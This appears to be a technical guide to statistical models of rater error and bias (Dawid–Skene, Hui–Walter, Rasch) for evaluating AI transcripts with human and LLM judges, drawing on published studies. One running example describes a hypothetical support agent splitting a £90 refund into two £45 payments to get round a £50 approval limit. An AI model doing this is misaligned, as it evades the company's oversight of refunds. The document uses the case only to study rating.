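The second context substitutes for a third rater. In a context with prevalence p, a rater flags a share f + p d of the transcripts, where f is the false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate minus f. If f and d are the same in both contexts, the rater's flagging rate changes by d times the difference in prevalence. These changes, together with the share of transcripts that both raters flag in each context, determine all six unknowns, except that a second solution with the classes swapped fits equally well.

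If prevalence is the same in both contexts, the second context adds nothing. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) uses simulations to show how the precision of the estimates depends on how much the prevalences differ.

Hui and Walter's own example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in two groups with very different prevalences. The estimates were 2.7% among 555 people from a school district and 72% among 1,322 from a sanatorium study. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The agreement is reassuring, but those patients came from the same sanatorium study, so it doesn't show whether the tests missed the same proportion of cases in the school district.

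That assumption of equal error rates is exactly what is in doubt when we ask whether raters treat coding and support differently. Two raters and two contexts leave no spare information to test it with. Suppose the system fails in 10% of support transcripts and 30% of coding transcripts. Two equally good raters catch 80% of violations in both contexts, but flag 5% of clean support transcripts and 10% of clean coding transcripts. The Hui–Walter estimates are:

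| | Truth | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in support | 10% | 14% |
| Failure rate in coding | 30% | 42% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 68% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% and 10% | 3% |

The estimates fit every expected count exactly, but they put the gap between contexts at 28 points when the true gap is 20. The raw flagging rates of 12.5% and 31% give a gap of 18.5 points, which is closer. The correction makes the comparison worse because it attributes the raters' extra false alarms in coding to the system.

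*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* found that when detection rates differ between two populations, the estimated rate can be closer to that of the population with the higher prevalence, which has most of the positive cases.

With a third rater, an analyst can test the assumption that each rater's error rates are the same in both contexts. Under that assumption, three raters and two contexts give eight unknowns and 14 proportions, so the analyst can compare this model with one that has separate confusion matrices in each context. Both models still require conditional independence.

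With only two raters, another option is to split each context into groups where violations are more or less common. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* recommends this kind of split for a cattle vaccine trial, where a test might work differently in vaccinated and unvaccinated animals. It warns that wrongly assuming equal error rates gives only a spurious gain in statistical power. A company could split its coding transcripts between two customers whose tasks have different failure rates, and split its support transcripts the same way. Violations should be equally easy to spot in both groups within a context.

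### Error rates that change with the material

Comparing AI models or subjects raises the same problem as comparing contexts. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges mark exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, as correct or incorrect. Fiedler measured each judge's quality by the detection rate plus the clearance rate minus 1, which is the d used above.

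For one judge, Mistral Large, d was 0.52 on Qwen's mathematics answers and 0.40 on Gemma's. In biology, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, where the judge was hardly better than guessing.

Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of this bias, but widened the interval to range from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Correcting for error rates that differ between groups requires many more known answers than correcting for shared ones, especially when the judge is poor.

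Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a formula for the distortion in a comparison. In a context where the true failure rate is p,

measured rate − true rate = false-alarm rate × (1 − p) − miss rate × p

The error in a measured gap between two contexts is the error in the measured failure rate in one context minus the error in the other. Even a rater with identical error rates in both contexts distorts the gap if the true failure rates differ, because the context with fewer failures has more clean transcripts to flag by mistake and the other has more violations to miss.

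Crayton applied the formula to six language models that answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. An automatic scorer recorded whether each answer made an unsupported claim. Over 288 answers, the scorer had a high F1 score (a common summary of accuracy on the positive class) of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompting methods. With only 48 answers per method, these rates are very uncertain, and a test did not reject the hypothesis that they are equal.

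Crayton gives clearer evidence from a larger sample, comparing two of the prompts on 300 matched cases. The automatic scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims under the prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than under the neutral one. A second language model, used as the reference, found only 2.3 points more. The scorer's increase was therefore 7 points larger than the reference's, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Crayton had no human labels, so the result shows that the gap between the two raters changed with the prompt but doesn't show which rater was right.

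The instructions can also shift all the raters together. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four open-weight models score AI-written treatment advice for diabetes, with and without a list of the decisions each patient's case required. On a 100-point scale, the average score for the same advice was 8 to 50 points lower with the list, depending on the question. If a company gives its raters a detailed checklist for coding and only a general instruction for support, coding could look much worse for this reason alone, and no rater-by-context term would reveal it.

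### When difficulty or expertise decides who reads what

Companies often send difficult transcripts to experts. A many-facet Rasch model can adjust for this if raters have enough transcripts in common, because it compares their severity on those transcripts. But the shared transcripts must represent the rest of the work. If an expert and a non-expert both rate the routine transcripts but only the expert rates the hard ones, the model estimates the difference in their severity from routine transcripts and applies it to hard ones, where the difference may not be the same.

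Dawid–Skene has the same weakness. Suppose B catches 90% of obvious violations and 30% of hidden ones, and never flags a clean transcript. All the violations in the transcripts that B shares with other raters are obvious, so B's estimated detection rate is 90%. B then reads another 1,000 coding transcripts alone, 200 of which contain hidden violations, and flags 60. Dividing 60 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 67 violations, a third of the true number.

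An expert can also look severe because they catch violations that other raters miss. If A is the only rater who notices insecure code, the interaction term will count A's extra flags as severity in coding, which lowers the estimated failure rate towards the other raters' level. Someone has to read the transcripts that only A flags to find out whether A catches real violations, makes mistakes or holds a different standard.

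The simplest safeguard is to assign a small random share of each context's transcripts to all the raters, whatever their expertise. For the other transcripts, the company should record why each one went to a particular rater, so that the analyst can include the reason in the model.

Automatic systems also sort transcripts by difficulty. The scorer in Crayton's study used fixed rules for clear cases and sent ambiguous ones to a language model. In a sample chosen to include many difficult answers, the language model handled 48% of the answers. The F1 score was 0.545 on those answers and 0.762 on the rest. Crayton points out that the language model received the harder answers, so the difference doesn't show that it is the worse scorer. But if a change in prompt makes more answers ambiguous, the language model will score a larger share of them, which may change the measured failure rate even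 if neither scorer changes.

Differences in the mix of cases can also look like favouritism. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on records of clinical AI agents with errors planted in them. The judges seemed to favour agents from their own model family, but the effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of error. An evaluator who finds a rater-by-context interaction should check whether one context has more of the errors that the rater tends to miss.

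A rater's bias may differ between contexts because the quality of the transcripts differs, not because of the context itself. Sunkavalli found that LLM judges' severity depended on how good an essay was. An essay with a very low human score has often been marked too harshly, so almost any second marker will seem lenient. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli took the English essays with two human scores, grouped them by one person's score and measured the judges against the other's.

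On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges were harsher, relative to people, on the better essays than on the weaker ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. If a system does better in support than in coding, judges who follow the pattern from the first two sets would understate the difference. A model in which severity depends on quality could explain that understatement without any bias against a context.

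### Nine language models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol report one of the most detailed tests of differential rater functioning in language models. It shows how LLM judges rate social media comments written by people, but not how they rate AI transcripts.

Nine language models answered ten questions about the hatefulness of 5,990 comments, each targeting one of 14 identity groups. The comments came from a collection in which 11,143 people had answered the same questions. Sachdeva and Boudol again kept the human scale fixed and estimated one interaction term for each model and group, 126 in all. As before, a more "severe" rater on this scale reports less hate speech.

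Of the 126 terms, 82 were significantly different from zero. Even at the loosest threshold the study marks (10%), chance alone would produce about 13. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. The models generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. The more capable models generally rated comments about Black people as less hateful than predicted, while the less capable ones rated them as more hateful.

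The human scale shows the shift that all nine language models share. If Sachdeva and Boudol had estimated the comments' hatefulness from the nine models alone, the analysis would have treated comments about Muslims as more hateful and found no common bias. But the analysis measures bias relative to people, so accurate language models would show the same pattern if the human raters were too lenient about comments that target Muslims.

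The number of significant terms is also a poor guide to how large the biases are. With thousands of comments and ten questions about each, even a small difference can be significant. The model treats the ten answers about a comment as independent evidence and the human estimates as exact, which makes the standard errors too small. The joint test result is so strong that differential functioning is very likely real, but some of the 82 terms might not remain significant in a more cautious analysis.

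Bias also varied between questions. In a separate analysis of 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each, 30 of 90 model-by-question terms were significant. All nine models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech overall, but they were generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. A company that asks "did the agent do anything unsafe?" in one context and asks about specific harms in another could therefore measure a difference between the contexts that comes from its choice of questions.

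Reversing the order of the ten questions also raised severity for most models. The rise was significant for four of them, which were the four least capable on a general index. For these four, the odds of choosing a higher category over the one below it fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. A factor of 1.84 reduces a 50% chance of the higher category to about 35%. An evaluator who compares contexts should therefore keep the questions and their order the same in both.

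### Twelve essay judges

Sunkavalli's audit is also about text written by people. On the Brazilian essays, the twelve judges' severities spanned 219 points of the 1,000-point scale, though their correlations with the human scores were all between .47 and .56. These correlations are low partly because of errors in the human scores, which came from essay-correction websites that don't show who marked each essay.

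Differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, while changes in those differences from one essay topic to another accounted for only 1.0%. For these judges, an average severity estimated on some topics would have worked fairly well on others from the same examination.

The judges' severity did not carry over to a different examination. Sunkavalli measured severity relative to the human scores, in units of those scores' standard deviation, and compared the Brazilian essays with a set of English ones. The judges' severities shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations, and the analysis flagged five of the 11 judges as functioning differently in the two sets. Language, essay type, scoring scale and human markers all differed between the sets, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the shifts.

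A further test changed only the scoring instructions. When the judges gave the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severities shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations. For several judges, the shift was as large as the difference between the two examinations. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hardly affected the judges' order in Portuguese (a rank correlation of .89) but changed it considerably in English (.56).

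Support and coding usually differ in both subject and instructions, so they may be more like two separate examinations than two essay topics in the same examination. This analogy isn't evidence about AI transcripts, but it suggests that a severity correction from one context needs testing before use in another.

### Drift over time

A rater's standards can also change over time, so the rating period acts like another context. If scores rise from March to August, the system may have improved or the raters may have become more lenient. In the AI interviewer study, for instance, the gap between the two main reviewers varied from batch to batch.

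Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, describes three ways to model this. The simplest adds one term for each period, which captures only the average change across raters. A more flexible model estimates a separate severity for each rater in each period, as if the periods had nothing to do with one another. Uto's own model links them:

s_rt ~ Normal(s_r,t−1, σ_r)

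A rater's severity in period t is thus close to their severity in the previous period, and σ_r measures how much the rater drifts. Linking the periods helps when each has few labels, because the estimate for one period also draws on labels from neighbouring periods. Under Uto's default prior, most raters are fairly stable. The median σ_r is about 0.14, on a scale where raters' starting severities have a standard deviation of 1.

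Gradual drift is a reasonable assumption for people, but LLM judges can change overnight. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in every case by more than chance could explain:

| Change of judge | Change in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
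| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so past updates don't help predict the next one. All the judges ran on one hosted platform, and the shifts may come partly from how the provider served the models. The cause makes little difference to an evaluator who uses the hosted service, because the scores change either way. A model like Uto's would tend to spread a sudden jump over several periods unless σ_r were large. When the date of an update is known, it is better to let severity change freely on that date.

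Drift is easier to separate from the system's behaviour than context is, because a rater can score the same transcript in March and again in August, and any consistent change in the scores must come from the rater. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays with both versions of a judge would detect each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays. People may remember a transcript or recognise it as a test, so old transcripts should be mixed in with new ones and left unmarked.

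No transcript comes from both coding and support, so bias by context can't be checked as simply. The closest check is to plant the same kind of violation, such as an agent revealing a password, in transcripts from both contexts and see whether raters catch it equally often. Even then, the violation may be easier to find in a short support conversation than in a long coding session.

### A programming tutor rated by context

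Shin, Li and colleagues applied a Rasch model to AI output in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*. Two experts read all 249 exchanges between students on a C++ course and CodeHelp, a tutor based on a language model. They judged whether each reply met each of five criteria, such as locating the student's mistake and giving relevant guidance. The model added context to the usual Rasch terms by letting the chance of meeting a criterion depend on whether the student had supplied enough information.

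Sufficient information raised the estimated chance of success by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the criterion. Every interval included zero, which is unsurprising because the experts judged the information insufficient in only 5% of exchanges. The experts also supplied these context labels, so a rater who disliked a reply may have been more willing to call the question unclear to excuse it.

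An exploratory version of the model added the topics of the student's question. Replies to questions about code construction were 14 percentage points more likely to identify the mistake and 18 points less likely to give relevant guidance. Adding the topics did not improve the model's predictions, so Shin and colleagues treat these patterns as tentative.

The results also show that an adjusted score can depend heavily on the context chosen as the reference point. Shin and colleagues conclude that identifying and locating mistakes were the hardest criteria, with an 18–19% chance of success at their reference point. On the questions students actually asked, however, the tutor did worst at giving relevant guidance. Raters judged that it did this in only 40% of the exchanges, but that it met each of the other two criteria in about half. Adding the topic effects to the published difficulties gives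 rates close to these, so the reference point seems to be a question about no topic at all.

The two raters' severities were almost equal, at −0.036 and +0.036 logits, but the model had no term for bias by context, and similar averages don't rule out such bias. The model also assumed that each rater was equally severe on every criterion, but the raters' order reversed between two of the criteria. Rater 1 said that the tutor had located the mistake in 54% of exchanges and Rater 2 in 48%, while for correct next steps the figures were 83% and 87%. These differences may be partly chance.

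Because both experts read every exchange, Shin and colleagues could add rater-by-topic terms without collecting more labels. Those terms would show whether the experts' relative severity changed with the topic. But the terms couldn't show whether the tutor gave worse guidance about code construction or both experts expected more of the tutor on that topic.

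## Disagreement about what the right label is

Dawid–Skene gives each transcript one true class, and the basic Rasch model gives it one level of quality, so both treat any consistent difference between raters as a result of the raters' errors or severity. This is reasonable if a rater skims a transcript and misses something, but harder to defend if two raters notice the same things and disagree about whether they amount to a violation.

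### Three strict raters out of ten

Suppose a company tells its support agent not to refund more than £50 without approval. A customer asks for a £90 refund, and the agent makes two payments of £45. Seven of the company's ten raters say the agent followed the instruction, because neither payment was over the limit. The other three say it broke the instruction by getting round it.

All ten raters read the same 1,000 transcripts, and each applies their own reading without a slip:

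| Transcripts | Seven literal raters | Three strict raters |
|---|---|---|
| 200 plain breaches | yes | yes |
| 200 workarounds | no | yes |
| 600 with neither | no | no |

A two-class Dawid–Skene model fits these labels best when only the plain breaches count as violations. The estimated prevalence is then 20%, and the seven literal raters appear to make no errors. The three strict raters flag 200 of the 800 transcripts classed as clean, which gives them a false-alarm rate of 25%, the same as rater A's in the opening example. If six of the ten raters had read the instruction strictly, the best fit would also count the workarounds as violations. The estimated prevalence would then be 40%, and the four literal raters would appear to miss half of the violations.

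The Rasch model needs some disagreements in both directions, so suppose each rater also makes a careless error on 5% of transcripts. A strict rater then fails about 219 transcripts that a literal rater passes, and passes about 39 that the literal rater fails. By the pass/fail calculation, the strict rater is ln(219/39), or 1.7 logits, more severe.

Suppose half of the transcripts involve refunds and all the workarounds are among them. The difference in severity is 2.6 logits on refunds and zero on everything else. A single severity for each strict rater is wrong for both halves, which tends to raise these raters' infit and outfit. An analyst could conclude that they are erratic, although they applied the same reading every time. By estimating separate severities for refunds and other topics, the analyst would describe the pattern better but would still be treating it as rater bias.

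The mathematics is the same whatever the reason for the difference. The three raters may have learned an outdated policy, or they may understand the current one and think that a workaround breaks it. All three flagged the same 200 "clean" transcripts, whereas independent false alarms would overlap on only about a dozen. This overlap shows that the raters have something in common, but it could be a shared mistake or a shared opinion.

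### How rater groups differ in DICES

Critics object that single-truth models treat the majority's opinion as a fact and the minority's as a mistake. This matters for safety because a chatbot's users also differ in what they find harmful. *DICES Dataset* deliberately describes differences between raters as diversity and doesn't assume that developers should remove them.

In its main sample, 123 raters in the United States each labelled all 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, defined by three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. They later dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast, which left 104.

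In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one conversation in 50, and this one was chosen as an illustration. The history of lynching makes a real difference between the groups plausible, but one example can't show how common such differences are.

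Homan and colleagues also analysed all 1,340 DICES conversations, with ratings from 252 people in the United States and India. Their models give each conversation and each rater a separate effect, and add effects for demographic groups. Race and gender had no clear effects on their own, but some combinations did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so. Adding these combinations improved the models' predictions only slightly, by about 25 points of log predictive density across tens of thousands of ratings.

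*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measured whether raters agree more within their group than with everyone else. On the 350 conversations, White men had a Krippendorff's alpha of .218 with one another, and the matching figure for their agreement with other raters was .173. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly 3 to 1, compared with a little under 2 to 1 among all raters. Asian women agreed less with one another (.073) than with everyone else (.134), so they did not share a standard as a group.

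Each of these two groups had only nine members. To test the results, Prabhakaran and colleagues randomly shuffled the raters' demographic profiles and recalculated the figures. After they corrected for the number of tests, two of the DICES results on these measures remained significant: the ratio of within-group to outside agreement for White men and the unusually high agreement of Latine women with other raters.

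Demographic groups may also be a poor guide to individual standards. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared 112 of the DICES raters with GPT-4. The standard deviation of each rater's correlation with GPT-4 was 0.107 overall, and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups defined by race and gender. A rater's group therefore did little to predict how closely they would agree with the model.

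Movva and colleagues randomly split the raters into halves and found a correlation of .95 between the two halves' average ratings. The share of people who object to a conversation is therefore repeatable, but this is not evidence of a consensus, because a stable 70–30 split would be repeatable too.

Some of the disagreement is surely noise. *DICES Dataset* acknowledges that its analysis doesn't fully separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design. The rule that a single "yes" makes a conversation unsafe also magnifies mistakes. A rater who answers "yes" by accident 2% of the time, independently on each of 16 criteria, would call 28% of safe conversations unsafe.

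### Crowd raters against safety experts

The same 350 conversations have gold labels from in-house trust-and-safety experts, who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. One expert labelled each conversation and five others checked the label. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation*, compared these labels with the crowd's majority vote:

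| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

If the experts' labels are treated as correct, the crowd's majority vote detects only 40% of unsafe conversations and labels 92% of safe ones correctly. If the crowd's majority vote is treated as correct, the experts detect 83% of unsafe conversations but label 39% of safe ones as unsafe. The estimates from a Dawid–Skene model fitted to all the labels would probably follow the crowd's standard, because the crowd supplies 104 labels per conversation and the experts supply one.

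In one disputed conversation, a user asks why Asian people are "so scrawny". The chatbot says it may not be the best one to ask, and asks why the user wants to know. The experts labelled the reply unsafe on the grounds of bias, while 70 of the 104 crowd raters thought it was safe.

How much crowd and expert raters disagreed depended on the reason for calling a conversation unsafe. Their labels correlated at .70 for political affiliation and .66 for harmful content, but only .39 for breaches of the company's policy guidelines. Both groups gave the policy reason about equally often, but for different conversations. Wang and colleagues suggest that crowd raters know less about how to apply the policy, whereas experts can't be expected to know how every group of users experiences sexism or other harms. They propose taking ground truth from both groups, depending on the question.

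An LLM judge can disagree with human raters just as systematically. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most of Movva and colleagues' raters called unsafe. In 17 of these, the user asked for advice and the chatbot gave an innocuous answer. GPT-4 was stricter than the raters in another 21 conversations, 15 of which involved stereotypes or a neutral reply to a hateful remark.

### When a rule supplies the standard

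Many companies want to know whether the system followed a policy, not what raters think of the transcript. A rater who ignores the policy is then making a mistake, however sincere their opinion. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this approach *prescriptive*, and call collecting raters' own opinions *descriptive*. They argue that dataset creators should choose one of the two, because a mixture neither surveys opinions properly nor applies a rule consistently.

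They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, with 60 raters randomly divided into three groups of 20. Agreement is measured by Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected statistic for more than two raters:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | .20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | .78 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 73% | .15 |

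Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, while a short definition removed none. Low agreement among raters who have only a brief rule is therefore weak evidence that a question is irreducibly subjective. The guidelines made people apply the same standard, but that standard may still be a bad one. Röttger and colleagues add that no guidelines cover every case, so some personal judgement remains.

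Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found, in *Judging facts, judging norms*, that asking raters only for facts and letting a program apply the rule gives different answers from asking raters whether the rule was broken. They invented rules about clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments, and collected labels for 2,000 images or texts under each rule. For every item, 20 people said whether it had each of three features that the rule prohibited, such as high sugar content. Another 20 saw the rule and said whether the item broke it.

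The factual answers implied more violations under all four rules. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Some of the difference could come from combining three answers, since one mistaken "yes" produces a violation. But people also reported 11 of the 12 features more often when they hadn't seen the rule. A company that replaces "did the agent break the policy?" with a factual checklist may therefore see its failure rate rise without any change in the agent. People also disagreed on the factual questions, such as whether a dog was large.

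### One transcript, three questions

The transcript with two £45 refunds shows the limits of each position. Suppose the company first asks whether the agent made any single payment above £50. The payment log shows that it didn't, so a rater who answers "yes" is wrong even if nine others give the same answer. Any disagreement on this question comes from mistakes, so there is no reason to preserve it, and the company doesn't need a statistical model for any transcript whose log it can check.

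The instruction doesn't say whether the limit applies to each payment or to the total, so it is less clear whether the agent broke it. Until the company decides, neither group of raters is making an error. If it decides the limit applies to the total, the correct failure rate in the ten-rater example is 40%, and the majority was wrong about half of the violations. Dawid–Skene would still estimate 20% from the old labels, so the company would need to relabel the workarounds or add gold transcripts that reflect its decision.

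Finally, suppose the company asks whether the agent's closing message was condescending. It could write a rule for this too, such as labelling a message condescending if it "explains something the customer has already said they know". Raters would probably agree more, but their labels would measure whether the message fits that description. If 30% of customers feel talked down to by a message that doesn't fit it, the company would miss a real problem. The share of people who find the message condescending is a better answer here than a single true class. Raters can still make errors, for instance by not reading to the end, but a minority answer alone isn't evidence of an error.

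### Models that allow more than one standard

Anthropologists faced the same problem when they interviewed people about cultures whose beliefs they didn't know. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) estimated the correct answers and each informant's knowledge together, much as Dawid–Skene does. Such estimates make sense only if the informants share a culture. Researchers usually check this by building a table of chance-corrected agreement between every pair of informants and calculating its eigenvalues, each of which measures how much of the agreement one pattern accounts for. If the largest eigenvalue is more than three times the second largest, they conclude that the informants share one standard.

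The check can miss a sizeable minority. In the ten-rater example the ratio is about 5, so the raters would pass as a single culture, even though three of them disagree with the other seven on a fifth of the transcripts. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied the check to panels of four personas, all played by the same language model. Every panel passed for all 20 countries tested, with median ratios above 22, though the personas disagreed on about a tenth of the scenarios. Personas that share a model are likely to agree closely, so a high ratio is weak evidence that people in those countries share a standard.

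If the analyst knows which group each rater belongs to, the model can give each transcript a separate true label for each group. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) do this in *NUTMEG*. When rater r from group g labels transcript i,

P(label l) = γ_r × [l = T_ig] + (1 − γ_r) × ξ_r(l)

T_ig is the group's true label, and the square bracket equals 1 if l matches it and 0 otherwise. With probability γ_r, the rater reports the group's label. Otherwise, the rater picks a label from a personal distribution, ξ_r, that doesn't depend on the transcript.

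In simulations where 20% of raters belonged to a minority group, Dawid–Skene and other single-truth models recovered fewer of the minority's labels as the two groups disagreed more often. The new model recovered most of them. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at .81 with the true values, compared with .58 for MACE, the single-truth model it most resembles. But the simulated raters behaved almost exactly as the new model assumes. On real ratings, its labels helped train better predictors of how different groups judge politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

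If the groups aren't known, a *mixture model* can infer them by treating each rater's group as another latent variable. The model must also allow more than one truth. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of the anthropologists' theory that does this. *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing* (Moreno, Teh and colleagues, 2014) presents a model that finds clusters of similar raters but estimates only one truth, so it would identify the three strict raters as a cluster and still count their extra flags as errors.

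For yes/no labels, a model with two standards is equivalent to a single-truth model with up to four classes, one for each pair of answers. Three classes are enough for the ten raters' labels: plain breaches, workarounds and neither. The fitted model separates the workarounds perfectly, but it doesn't show whether they are violations or whether the strict raters' view is legitimate. If those raters had learned an outdated policy, the model would treat their misunderstanding as a second correct standard.

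Multilevel models treat the differences as a matter of degree. A conversation's tendency to get an "unsafe" rating from a rater is the sum of

conversation effect + rater effect + group effect + (group × conversation) effect

The group effect is an average difference in severity. Only the last term can represent a group's objection to particular conversations, such as the one about lynching. Homan and colleagues describe how to include such a term, but their main reported models leave it out. In some of those models, the relationship between raters' judgements and an expert's rating of how harmful the conversation was can vary by group. The judgements of Indigenous and South Asian raters were especially sensitive to the harm the expert rated.

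A model can also give each transcript several qualities, which raters weigh differently:

ln [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = w_r1 q_i1 + w_r2 q_i2 − s_r − t_k

For the refund agent, q_i1 could measure whether it followed the letter of its instructions and q_i2 whether it followed their purpose. Strict raters would give more weight to the second. This model may suit DICES, since the Rasch analysis by Niu and colleagues suggested several dimensions of harm. But if the weights are unrestricted, we can replace the two qualities with mixtures of them and adjust the weights to match without changing any probability. The analyst therefore has to fix what each dimension means, for example by asking raters separate questions about letter and purpose.

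### Why several standards need more overlap

A label from one group is only indirect evidence about another group's standard, so the model needs enough labels from each group. If 10% of raters belong to a minority and five random raters label each transcript, 59% of transcripts get no label from the minority. If the minority is 30% of raters, 17% of transcripts get none.

In Ivey and colleagues' simulations, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of the true labels of a 30% minority, but a 10% minority needed more than 15 labels per item for the same accuracy. The two groups agreed on 80% of items, so the majority's true labels would already have matched the minority's 80% of the time.

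If the analyst fits Dawid–Skene to each group separately, each group usually needs transcripts that three of its own raters have labelled. If the company sends each transcript to three of its ten raters at random, only one transcript in 120 will go to all three strict raters. It would do better to have all three strict raters and at least three of the literal raters label a common set of transcripts.

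Estimating differences between groups on a single transcript takes far more labels. With 23 Black and 25 White raters, the gap in the lynching example has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With three raters in each group, the standard error could be as high as 41 points. Partial pooling would reduce the noise, but with so few labels it would also hide most of the real differences.

In a Rasch model with a separate quality scale for each group, the raters within each group must also be connected. Even then, the groups' scales have unrelated zeros, so the labels can show that two groups rank the transcripts differently, but not whether one group sees worse behaviour overall or is more severe.

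## Checking the estimates against known labels and simpler methods

Software for Dawid–Skene and Rasch models reports an estimate of each rater's bias whether or not the estimate is right. Several checks can expose a bad fit. Some need no extra labels, but only transcripts with known labels can reveal errors that all raters share.

### Simulating labels and refitting

The first check uses made-up labels, which the analyst generates from the real list of who read which transcript and a chosen prevalence and set of error rates. Fitting the model to these labels shows whether it recovers the chosen values. Repeating this 200 times gives the average error and the spread of the estimates. With one rater per transcript, as in the opening example, the estimates would depend on the prior or the starting point, which would show that the design is at fault.

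Simulating raters who follow the model's assumptions doesn't test whether real raters follow them, so the analyst should also simulate labels that break the assumptions. For example, an analyst who suspects that raters miss hidden violations can simulate such misses and measure how far the estimated prevalence falls below the prevalence set in the simulation.

### Predicted and observed agreement

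A fitted Dawid–Skene model also predicts how often two raters should agree. Suppose B and C share 500 transcripts and the model has estimated their rates from the opening example, with a prevalence of 20%. The predicted counts are

both "yes": 500 × (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) = 50

both "no": 500 × (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9) = 350

They should agree on about 400 transcripts, with a standard deviation of about 9. If they agree on 440, they probably share mistakes that the model doesn't allow for.

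This check is empty when the only data are three raters' yes/no labels on the same transcripts, because the model can usually fit those counts exactly. With four raters, the analyst can run a version of it before fitting anything. Let e_ij be the share of transcripts that raters i and j both flag, minus the product of their separate flagging rates. Under conditional independence, e_ij equals p(1 − p) d_i d_j, so

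e_AB × e_CD = e_AC × e_BD = e_AD × e_BC

Suppose a fourth rater, D, catches 90% of violations and flags 10% of clean transcripts. All three products are then about 0.0058. If C and D are related LLM judges, and the share of transcripts flagged by both is 3 percentage points higher than the model implies, the first product rises to 0.0085 and the others don't change. But if four equally good raters all miss the same hard violations, every pair has the same excess agreement and the products stay equal.

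### Leaving out a rater or a link

Refitting the model without one rater shows how much the other estimates depend on that rater. In the earlier example, C1 and C2 are the same LLM judge under two names, and D and E are better, independent raters. With all four, the model estimates the copies' detection rate at 100%. Without C2, the remaining three raters are independent, and C1's estimated detection rate falls to the correct 60%. Removing D instead would leave the copies at 100%, so the analyst should try leaving out each rater in turn. If there are only three raters to begin with, leaving one out makes the model unidentifiable.

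In a Rasch model, the analyst can check the estimated difference in severity between two raters by leaving out their direct link and comparing them through other raters. Suppose B is 1.4 logits more severe than A on the transcripts they share. On other shared transcripts, C is 0.3 logits more severe than A, and B is 0.4 logits more severe than C. The comparison through C therefore makes B only 0.7 logits more severe than A, which is 0.7 less than the direct estimate. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.35, this discrepancy has a standard error of about 0.6 and could easily be due to chance. With four times as many shared transcripts, its standard error would be about 0.3, and the same discrepancy would suggest that the raters' relative severity depends on the transcripts.

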